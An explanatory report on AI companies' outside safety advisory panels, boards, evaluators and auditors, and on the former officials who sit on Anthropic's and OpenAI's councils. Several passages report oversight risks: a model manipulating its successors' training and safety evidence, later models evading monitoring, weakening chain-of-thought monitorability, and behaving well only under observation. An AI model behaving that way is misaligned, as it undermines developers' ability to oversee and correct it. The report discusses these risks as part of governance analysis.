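# Outside safety advisers at AI companies and how they differ from independent auditors

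## What is a safety advisory panel, and how does it differ from a board, an evaluator and an auditor?

An AI safety advisory panel is a group of outsiders whom an AI company appoints for advice that it is free to reject. Companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models yet built, have set up such panels on subjects from national security to mental health. Alongside these panels, a developer's own staff test its models, its directors supervise its executives, outside organisations run further tests, and governments have begun to pass laws. Auditors, who in finance and other industries check a company's statements against its records, have only started to work in AI. These bodies have widely different powers, but this is often unclear from the terms companies use for them.

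### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Along the way the developer saves copies, known as checkpoints, so a company rarely has just one model to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a 48-author proposal for outside checks on AI developers, describes a portfolio of checkpoints, research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product has.

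Before release, the company's staff test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes two stages in which internal teams first assess what the model can do and then assess the mitigations, the filters and other safeguards meant to prevent people from misusing those abilities. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has its own rules for models that reach either of two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

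A model can do harm before the public uses it. Companies use models internally, often before release, and this internal deployment may give a model access to valuable code and the company's research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a danger of such use, which is that a model could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. An outsider who tests only the public product cannot observe what a model does inside the company.

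Three kinds of document record the safety side of the process. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023 and writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. OpenAI now has two. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, contains the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI published the second in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

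A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. A risk report is a periodic written case that the risks from a company's models are acceptable. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a new model. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time, along with any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic redacts confidential material from the public version, but at least 200 employees receive the full text. The company writes all of these documents itself, and outsiders contribute to or comment on them.

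### Who does what

Management, meaning the chief executive and other senior staff, decides whether to use and release a model. At Anthropic, the final judgement on a risk assessment belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to management.

The board of directors supervises management on behalf of the company as a whole, and may delegate some of its powers to a board committee, a smaller group of directors. A board can have binding authority, meaning management must carry out its decisions, but it does not necessarily use that authority on each model. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the directors, ordinarily learn of a decision on a risk report after executives have made it. Both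 must explicitly approve the decision when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with other developers, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to existing dangers.

An advisory panel offers opinions and has no binding authority. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews a safety claim under an agreement with the developer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, is one of the best known. An embedded evaluator does the same kind of work, but its staff work inside the company and have access to internal systems.

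An auditor's task is wider. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation. They call either one an assessment. An audit is a systematic assessment that gives other people grounds to rely on a company's statements or on its compliance with a standard. A frontier AI audit assesses a developer's safety and security claims and practices in this way, and requires deep access to non-public information.

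A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the company. Some government bodies act as evaluators instead. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms, because governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists. They would have governments accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

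### Five questions that separate them

The table compares these bodies on five questions: what the body may see, who chooses what it examines, whether it may publish without permission, whether anyone must act on its findings, and who appoints, pays and dismisses it. The answers are typical ones, and individual arrangements differ. The row for auditors describes what Brundage and colleagues propose, because such auditing hardly exists yet.

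| Body | What it may see | Who chooses the subject | Publication | Duty to act on its findings | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | What the company shows it | Mostly the company | Depends on its terms | None | The company |
| Board committee | What it demands from management | The directors | Seldom publishes | Yes, within its delegated powers | The board appoints; the company pays |
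| Third-party evaluator | What its agreement allows | The company and the evaluator, by negotiation | Often needs the company's approval | None | The company, though some evaluators refuse payment |
| Frontier AI auditor | Internal systems, records and staff, in proportion to the audit | The auditor, against known standards | A summary or redacted report | Only where a law, contract or customer creates one | Usually the company, under rules that protect independence |
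| Regulator | What the law entitles it to | The law and the agency | As the law provides | Yes, within its legal powers | The state |

Access limits what anyone can find out. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its replies, as any customer can. A few get more access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it also received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it produces before answering. METR still could not establish whether later models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that this question requires deep access to internal systems, which evaluations before release do not traditionally include.

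Who chooses what to test matters almost as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, a team uses its own methods to test a particular capability. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on the company's tests. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, because few organisations had the equipment to repeat the company's experiments. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the rest. In the third kind, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, they tried biological scenarios they had devised themselves. Evaluators and specialists can therefore shape what they test, whereas methodology reviewers start from experiments that OpenAI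 has designed.

Companies differ in how freely they let outside assessors publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require an assessor to get written approval before publishing, and treat results from unreleased models as confidential. METR reports that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood the review to be for confidentiality. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Anthropic promises more freedom to the external reviewers of its risk reports, who may publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct, as long as they keep confidential details secret. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed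 AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR more editorial independence than earlier work of this kind had.

None of this obliges a company to act on the findings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the new laws, says the company "may solicit" input from external experts. Anthropic wants its reviewers' judgements to carry significant weight with the public and its own employees, but the timetable in its policy makes it harder for them to influence the decision itself. A reviewer receives the risk report at about the same time as the board, ordinarily after the executives have approved it, and then has 30 days to comment. The company usually also asks some trusted outsiders for feedback on the draft. An auditor's findings would not bind anyone by themselves either, but they gain force if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on a satisfactory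 report.

Outside assessors can depend on a company for access as well as money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their findings, and some decline. According to its web page *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that takes no fee can therefore still lose the access it most needs. A company can reduce this dependence by giving up some control over the choice of outsiders. Anthropic (2026) took a step in that direction in April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its selection of external reviewers.

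### One claim, three examinations

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, is about to release a model and claims that its safeguards stop people from using it to make biological weapons. Its staff sent the model 1,000 dangerous requests, and a filter blocked 990 of them.

A retired public-health official sits on Larkfield's advisory panel. She reads a briefing, listens to a presentation and asks why every test consisted of a single blunt question. She points out that a patient attacker would split the problem into twenty innocent-looking questions, and she recommends another month of testing. Her advice is useful and may be the most important the company receives, but she cannot check the figure of 990, and Larkfield can still release the model on schedule.

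An evaluator signs an agreement for three weeks' work and receives the model both with and without its filter. Without the filter, the model gives real help, so the product's safety depends on the filter. The evaluator tries 200 patient attacks, and 60 succeed. After Larkfield improves the filter, 4 succeed. The evaluator sends its report to Larkfield for review, and a paragraph about the work appears in the system card. The finding is reliable for the version the evaluator tested.

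An auditor starts from the claim and asks what else would have to be true for it to hold. She repeats a sample of Larkfield's own tests, compares the results with the logs, and checks that customers receive the same version that the evaluator attacked. She also interviews staff and reads the records of the release decision. She finds that a partner firm has been using a preview without any filter, and that a manager signed the release checklist before the improved filter had passed its tests. Her report concludes that the claim is true of the public product but not of the company as a whole. It also states how much confidence that conclusion deserves and which changes at Larkfield would make it out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for rating confidence, the AI Assurance Levels.

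In this story, the evaluator's result is sound for the one version it covers, but a reader who took it as a result about the company would be making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

### Why the labels mislead

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, though its name suggests a panel of outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the group, and OpenAI called it "an independent Board oversight committee" when it announced the committee's new form. "Independent" here means that the directors are separate from management. According to the same announcement, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so much of what the directors know comes from the people they oversee.

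METR also called its work on GPT-5.6 Sol independent, and opened its account with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Calling both the committee and METR "independent" is defensible, but the word means something different in each case. The committee has formal standing in the company. METR had none, but it chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions.

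"External" is an even looser term. It covers both a biologist who completes a survey about a model and a reviewer who reads an unredacted report, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. An external review may also cover only part of a report. METR's publication list, *Updates*, lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, each about a single section.

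Specialists disagree about what counts as an "audit". After METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to say that METR had audited either model. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, there was no formal expectation that the findings would influence deployment, and OpenAI had not given the testers the final version of GPT-4. Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR staff, write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, but they also count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. The two statements are compatible only if the lowest level falls short of the full definition, and people who read only a headline would probably miss that qualification. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap, because the public takes an audit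 as a guarantee against fraud when the auditor has promised less. On the proposed AI scale, audits at the two lower levels may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

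## Who sits on these panels, and why are so many of them former national-security officials?

Companies mostly choose advisory panel members to suit the task they have in mind. Anthropic wanted help with US government work, so it chose people who had run parts of that government. When OpenAI wanted advice on how ChatGPT affects its users' mental health, it chose psychologists and other researchers. Former security officials are prominent partly because they fill Anthropic's council, and partly because both companies have also brought them in as employees, directors and individual advisers. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may have similar panels, so a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI does not cover the whole industry.

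### Anthropic's council

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, with eleven inaugural members, and said it planned to announce more in the coming months (Anthropic, 2025). All eleven had worked in or for the federal government, some for Democrats and some for Republicans. The table groups them by former post and adds the main outside roles Anthropic listed at the time.

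| Group | Member | Former post | Other roles in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri, member of the Select Committee on Intelligence | Director of Nightwing, a cyber company, and of a healthcare company |
| Senators | Jon Tester | Senator for Montana, chairman of the subcommittee on defence spending | University fellow and television analyst |
| Intelligence | David Cohen | Deputy Director of the CIA | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
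| Intelligence | Dave Luber | Director of Cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA) | None listed |
| Intelligence | Christopher Fonzone | General Counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, later a senior Justice Department lawyer | None listed |
| Defence | Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, director of Leidos and CAE |
| Nuclear weapons | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump | Chief executive of Wolverine Global |
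| Nuclear weapons | Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency under Biden, earlier director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed |
| Advisers in Congress | Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson | Telecoms executive, member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Advisers in Congress | Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer | Fellow at the Hoover Institution, member of the same commission |
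| Advisers in Congress | Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) still named Blunt and Cohen as members in November 2026, but the status of the other nine is unclear.

Anthropic asked the council to help it "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, in fields from cybersecurity to intelligence analysis. It also asked members to help deepen its partnerships with public bodies and to support the development of industry standards for using AI responsibly in national security. The announced tasks do not include testing models, reading risk reports or advising on whether to release a model. The work on standards comes closest to safety,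 but it concerns how governments use AI.

The same announcement credited model testing to government bodies rather than the council. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy had assessed whether Anthropic's models might reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the models' abilities in biology, cyber operations and AI research. The announcement also listed Anthropic's government business: a version of Claude for national-security customers, a $200 million partnership with the Department of Defense, access for 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Anthropic did not disclose the council members' pay, their terms of office or what they could see inside the company.

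On this evidence, the council is a body for government business and policy. Calling it a safety panel goes further than the text supports, although several members know a good deal about dangerous technology.

### OpenAI's consultants and councils

OpenAI's arrangements are more scattered. In May 2024, after the two leaders of its long-term AI risk team left and the company disbanded the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors led it, and senior employees filled the remaining seats. OpenAI said the committee would also consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former NSA director of cybersecurity, the post Luber also held, and John Carlin, a former senior Justice Department official.

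Joyce said he was happy to support OpenAI's security and safety work, according to Observer. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had not disclosed how many outsiders it would consult, who the others were, or how much influence they would have. The committee had 90 days to review the company's processes and report to the board. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that with Altman in charge she did not expect the other members to have anything close to an equal voice. If she was right about those members, who included directors and senior scientists, the two consultants without seats had even less influence. OpenAI later turned the group into the board committee that now supervises safety.

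Its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has a clearer brief. OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* counted eight members at the time, with Stanford and Oxford among their institutions. By June 2026 OpenAI's own page named six, and nobody from either university was among them. The six are:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health;
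- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at a non-profit concerned with AI and children;
- Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech who works on technology and mental health;
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who also designs digital games for mental health;
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety;
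- Robert Ross, who began as a paediatrician and later ran The California Endowment, a health foundation.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council members' role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. They meet regularly to discuss subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. The page reports that while OpenAI was building parental controls, it asked individual members which controls should come first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and that their comments changed the tone of the messages. This influence was small, but the account of it is more specific than anything either company said about its security advisers' influence in the announcements above. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A separate group of clinicians tests how ChatGPT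 responds in realistic situations.

Much less is known about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. There appears to be no public list of its members or public statement of its remit. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter to the council, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the recipients that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". This is good evidence that the council exists and that three well-placed employees believed it had some part in oversight. It does not show whether the members are outsiders, or whether "advisory" accurately describes their powers.

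The most senior recent appointee, former Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll, will advise OpenAI individually rather than as a panel member. On 2 November 2026 the company announced that he would become Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a post it created for him. He will advise its leaders and outside partners on using AI to strengthen national and cyber security, with particular attention to US allies, and will help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?* adds that he will suggest policy and strategy changes that could speed AI adoption in national security. Driscoll had resigned from the Army post in September after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

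He explained the move as a way to help the United States and its allies use the technology "responsibly, for the people who keep us safe". Altman spoke of spreading what he calls democratic AI. Both men were talking about adoption, and none of the duties OpenAI has described involves judging whether a model is safe enough to release. A single counsellor also has no colleagues to form a collective view with, so outsiders will find it harder to learn of any disagreement between him and the company.

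### What former officials know

Some of the information an AI company needs about weapons is classified. If a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear device, for example, the company's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is accurate. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the Department of Energy's nuclear experts and with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby both led. A former head of the agency must still protect its secrets, but she can tell a company which laboratory has the right specialists, how to frame a test that they are allowed to run, and which of its worries are misplaced.

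Cyber expertise applies more directly. Luber spent 38 years as a civil servant and specialised in cyber operations, including threats from other states. Someone with that background can judge whether a model's skill at finding software flaws would help a capable attacker, and whether the company could keep such an attacker out of its network.

None of the eleven biographies Anthropic published mentions biology, medicine or public health, although help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers developers test their models for. If Anthropic had assembled its council to review the main dangers, it would surely have included a specialist in one of those fields.

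Former national-security officials also know about keeping secrets. A developer's most valuable asset is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting its weights and training supercomputers was one reason OpenAI gave for appointing Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* (2024). The threat has since become more concrete. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn the industry's attention to espionage. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and warned that foreign states might pressure its employees.

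Former security officials have spent their careers protecting secrets, and AI companies have hired them for that experience. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. These are full-time posts with access to buildings, logs and personnel files. An adviser who attends occasional meetings can comment on the plan for protecting the model weights, but employees have to carry it out. The need to keep secrets is therefore a strong argument for hiring former officials, but a weaker one for putting them on a panel.

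Security expertise can also conflict with outside scrutiny. Security specialists usually want fewer people to have access to sensitive systems, but evaluators and auditors need more access than most of them now get. A panel drawn entirely from the security world may lean towards restricting access without anyone intending it. A panel that also had expertise in evaluation or auditing could at least debate which restrictions protect the public and which only protect the company from criticism.

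### Hiring for Washington

Third, former officials know how agencies behave, including who must approve a contract, which office will object, and what an unexpected letter from a department means. This knowledge has become more valuable as the US government has become both a customer of AI companies and a threat to their business. In *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report on the companies' efforts to win favor with the White House, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 counted at least two former Trump officials who had joined Anthropic during the year and at least three who had joined OpenAI.

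Anthropic brought in two former White House officials, Chris Liddell and Sihao Huang. Liddell, deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the board in February. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, cited his experience in governance and technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took charge of Anthropic's strategy for computing power in September. Around the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the National Cyber Director, had joined its national-security policy team.

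Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told the same outlet that the companies understand how many ways the administration can pressure them, including through government purchasing, export controls and the power to label a supplier a security risk. She said the officials are attracted because they may find they can shape AI policy more from inside a company than from inside the government, and because they can take part in what may be some of the largest stock-market listings in history. Fontaine, a member of Anthropic's council, was chief executive of her think tank when Anthropic formed the council. Her account is still persuasive because it explains why officials from both parties and many specialities are in demand, including people who know little about weapons.

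OpenAI's other hires fit her explanation. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, would lead a new team on the company's policy and internal governance. In September, the company recruited Jessica Schumer and Caulder Harvill-Childs for its dealings with US states, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Schumer had been a chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Harvill-Childs had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its programme for foreign governments, according to eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* (2025).

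In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that tracks officials' moves into industry, published a list of 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to AI businesses. By the following week the list had passed 100. Aya Dardari's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published by the group, lists 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) explains that the group searched for former officials now on the staff or board of an AI business. The group defined such businesses broadly enough to include chip makers, lobby groups and venture capital firms.

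These figures show that many former officials have moved to AI companies, but not whether the number is unusual, because the Revolving Door Project did not compare AI with banking or defence, or allow for how fast the companies were growing. The list also leaves out former Trump officials, and its method does not cover people who only advise a company, so Cohen and Hruby would not qualify through their seats on Anthropic's council. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service may also have pushed out senior people who had meant to stay, but responds that they could have found work in other industries.

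### Anthropic's council and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense in 2026 severely tested the idea that well-connected advisers help a company maintain good relations with the government. The company's advisory council was six months old at the time and included a former acting Secretary of Defense. One of its stated purposes was to deepen partnership with the public sector.

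The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for assurances that it would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), the refusal angered Hegseth, and on the day the arrangement collapsed in late February, Altman announced that OpenAI would take Anthropic's place. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, 财联社 reported.

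It is unclear whether the council played any part in this, publicly or privately. Its mandate gave it no role in negotiating contracts or deciding which military uses to refuse. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors did support it publicly. More than 30 people from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief on its side (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

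The advisers may still have been useful. They may have predicted the department's reaction correctly and lost the argument, or Anthropic may have understood the consequences and accepted them. But the outcome shows that connections can achieve only so much when the two sides want incompatible things. Liddell's years in Trump's White House did not prevent the break either, though he had joined the board only two weeks earlier.

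Anthropic's executives led the visible efforts when the company later tried to repair relations. Amodei dined with Trump and attended his lunch for AI executives. In August the company made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked in Obama's White House and been an Anthropic trustee since January, its first chief global affairs officer. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company wanted a consensus builder who knew both government and AI, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Cuéllar thus moved from the trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, to the management whose decisions the trust monitors.

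Ties to one party can hurt a company's standing with the other. The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's earlier hiring of former Biden staff had irritated Trump officials who worked on AI. The company considered a Republican for a senior government-relations post, then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. A bipartisan council could help limit that risk, which may be why Anthropic paired senators from different parties and two nuclear chiefs from successive administrations.

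### What a political connection is worth

Economists have studied this question in other industries, usually by measuring the abnormal return, the part of a company's share-price movement on the day of an announcement that the wider market does not explain. Wang (2014), in *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors & Contractors’ Excessive Profits*, summarises a 2009 study by Goldman, Rocholl and So, who found a positive abnormal return when American companies nominated directors with a background in the federal government, the military or Congress. This indicates that investors expected the connections to make the companies more profitable.

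Kang and Zhang, in *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?*, found less favorable results. Investors reacted more negatively to the appointment of directors who had worked in government, these directors were more likely to miss board meetings, and their companies had poorer operating performance. These disadvantages largely disappeared at companies that sold a lot to government, operated in regulated industries, or had politically connected directors. This exception partly reconciles the two studies. A former official may be a poor director in general but still useful to a company when the government is a large customer or a strict regulator, as is increasingly the case for AI developers.

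*Political Connections and Government Contracting*, a study of purchasing by governments worldwide, found that companies with former military personnel from the purchasing country in their management won defence contracts worth around 40 per cent more. The effect was stronger for high-ranking personnel. Companies that already expect large contracts have more reason to hire retired officers, so the officers may not account for the whole 40 per cent. Companies can also benefit when their own people go into government. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2020) examined the Defense Department's Senate-confirmed appointees under six administrations and found that share prices rose at the companies they came from.

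Companies appear to seek these connections when they face political risk. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (2025), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's political risk, a sizeable rise for the sample, made the company 7.7 per cent more likely to appoint a politically connected director. The share of such directors fell when other risks rose. Companies facing political uncertainty also preferred directors with experience in the federal executive or legislature to those with state or local experience. The effect is modest, but the pattern resembles the one at Anthropic and OpenAI.

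All of this research concerns directors, managers or appointees to public office, and none of it measures how much a company benefits from having a former official on an advisory panel. An adviser has fewer duties than a director and probably less influence, so the benefit should be smaller. Driscoll's post is closer to the jobs in the contracting study, because he will work with the company's teams and with governments. The findings still show that a former official can be valuable to a company for reasons unrelated to the quality of his safety advice.

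### The case against relying on them

Critics have a point about expertise, because few security officials have worked on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Korbak and colleagues, for example, wrote in their letter that monitorability, the ability of staff to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, was getting worse in frontier models. To judge whether a new design would weaken it further, an adviser has to understand how training shapes the chain of thought. None of the biographies of Anthropic's eleven panel members mentions research on machine learning.

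Defenders of such appointments can argue that security services have long dealt with a related problem, the trusted insider who behaves well under observation and badly otherwise. An intelligence officer would know to ask who can see the logs, what happens after a first suspicious act, and whether the people doing the monitoring have a reason to overlook bad news. But unlike a human spy, a model has no past for investigators to check, can run as thousands of copies, and can behave differently overnight after a new round of training. The comparison therefore helps an adviser ask good questions but is much less useful for judging the answers. A company can appoint people with both security and technical backgrounds, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it put Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked for the US government's AI testing centre, on its board.

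The second objection, made by Dardari, is that former officials help the industry win "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts". She cites Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who held senior defence posts under Biden and now work on national security at OpenAI. She discusses these hires alongside the companies' spending on federal lobbying. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million directly and $1.54 million on outside firms in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million and $660,000. The Next Web (2026) made a narrower criticism of Ball's appointment, that when an architect of federal AI policy joins a leading AI company, it becomes hard to separate writing the rules from benefiting from them.

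Advisers can also have their own interests. When Shanahan joined Anthropic's council, he was a director of Leidos, a large government contractor, and Blunt was on the board of a cyber company. Hodges and Kuiken belonged to a commission that advises Congress on China, including on export controls for the chips AI companies need. These overlaps are not evidence of misconduct, and people with recent experience nearly always have some. They matter more on a panel that helps a company find government customers than in a technical review, because an adviser's other employers may be selling to the same departments. Members could address much of the problem by publishing their pay, shareholdings and the subjects on which they recuse themselves.

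Another worry is that a company can borrow an adviser's credibility without submitting to her judgement. The clearest statement of this worry concerns a different kind of panel, a commission that OpenAI appointed in April 2025 to advise on its charitable work. Its members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who later joined the well-being council. At the time, OpenAI needed California's attorney general to approve a plan to loosen its non-profit parent's control of the business. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the appointments could help OpenAI "shore up credibility". Orson Aguilar, one of the non-profit leaders who wanted the attorney general to intervene, praised the members as individuals but called the commission "a calculated distraction", according to Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta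 and other philanthropy advisers* (2025).

Aguilar complained that the commission's task did not address the question people were asking. The same could happen with security advisers. Someone who reads that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic may assume that he has examined its models and found them acceptable, but the company has claimed only that he will help with government applications, partnerships and standards. Anthropic stated the council's purpose openly, so it would be unfair to accuse it of deception. The misunderstanding is still convenient for the company, which could clear up most of it by publishing what the members have seen and what they have advised.

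## What can an advisory panel actually review?

Advisers can judge only the material they see, and companies have published little about what that material is. It may be a briefing by management, a finished document, an answer to an adviser's question, or a raw record such as a log. Each gives advisers a different depth of access and lets them notice different problems.

### Four depths of access

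In a briefing, managers describe a model or a decision, usually with slides, and take some questions at the end. An adviser can spot a weak argument or suggest a threat the company has not considered. She is unlikely to notice an omission, because she knows only what the managers presented.

An adviser can read finished documents, such as system cards, risk reports and draft policies, at her own pace. She can compare them and notice when a safeguard in last year's policy is missing from this year's. But company staff chose which tests to describe and how to summarise them.

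Advisers gain some control over what they review once they can ask staff their own questions. An adviser might ask, for example, which experiments the company runs without monitoring, which few managers would volunteer in a presentation. But the answer depends on what the staff member knows, and the adviser normally has to take it on trust.

Raw records are the model checkpoints, test transcripts and incident logs from which staff prepare everything else a panel might review. An outsider can use a checkpoint to run tests the company did not think of, and can use transcripts and logs to recalculate the company's figures or find events its staff overlooked. This work takes time, skill and computing power, and the results can still be misleading if the records were selected in a misleading way.

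### What companies have disclosed

When Anthropic announced its national-security council, it did not specify what information members could see, and OpenAI was no more specific in 2024 about its consultants Rob Joyce and John Carlin. IT Brew reported that OpenAI did promise to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, as far as security allowed. Outsiders would still not have learned which recommendations OpenAI had rejected, or the evidence for any of them.

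Members of OpenAI's well-being council commented on parental controls while the company was still developing them, so they saw or heard about some unfinished work. No comparable information about the Mission Advisory Council appears to be public.

A board committee is better placed than an advisory panel to get information from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee often asked for more information or data before its final review of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's non-profit parent, quotes him as saying that some of these requests delayed the model. An adviser can ask the same question as a director, but the company does not have to delay a release until it answers her.

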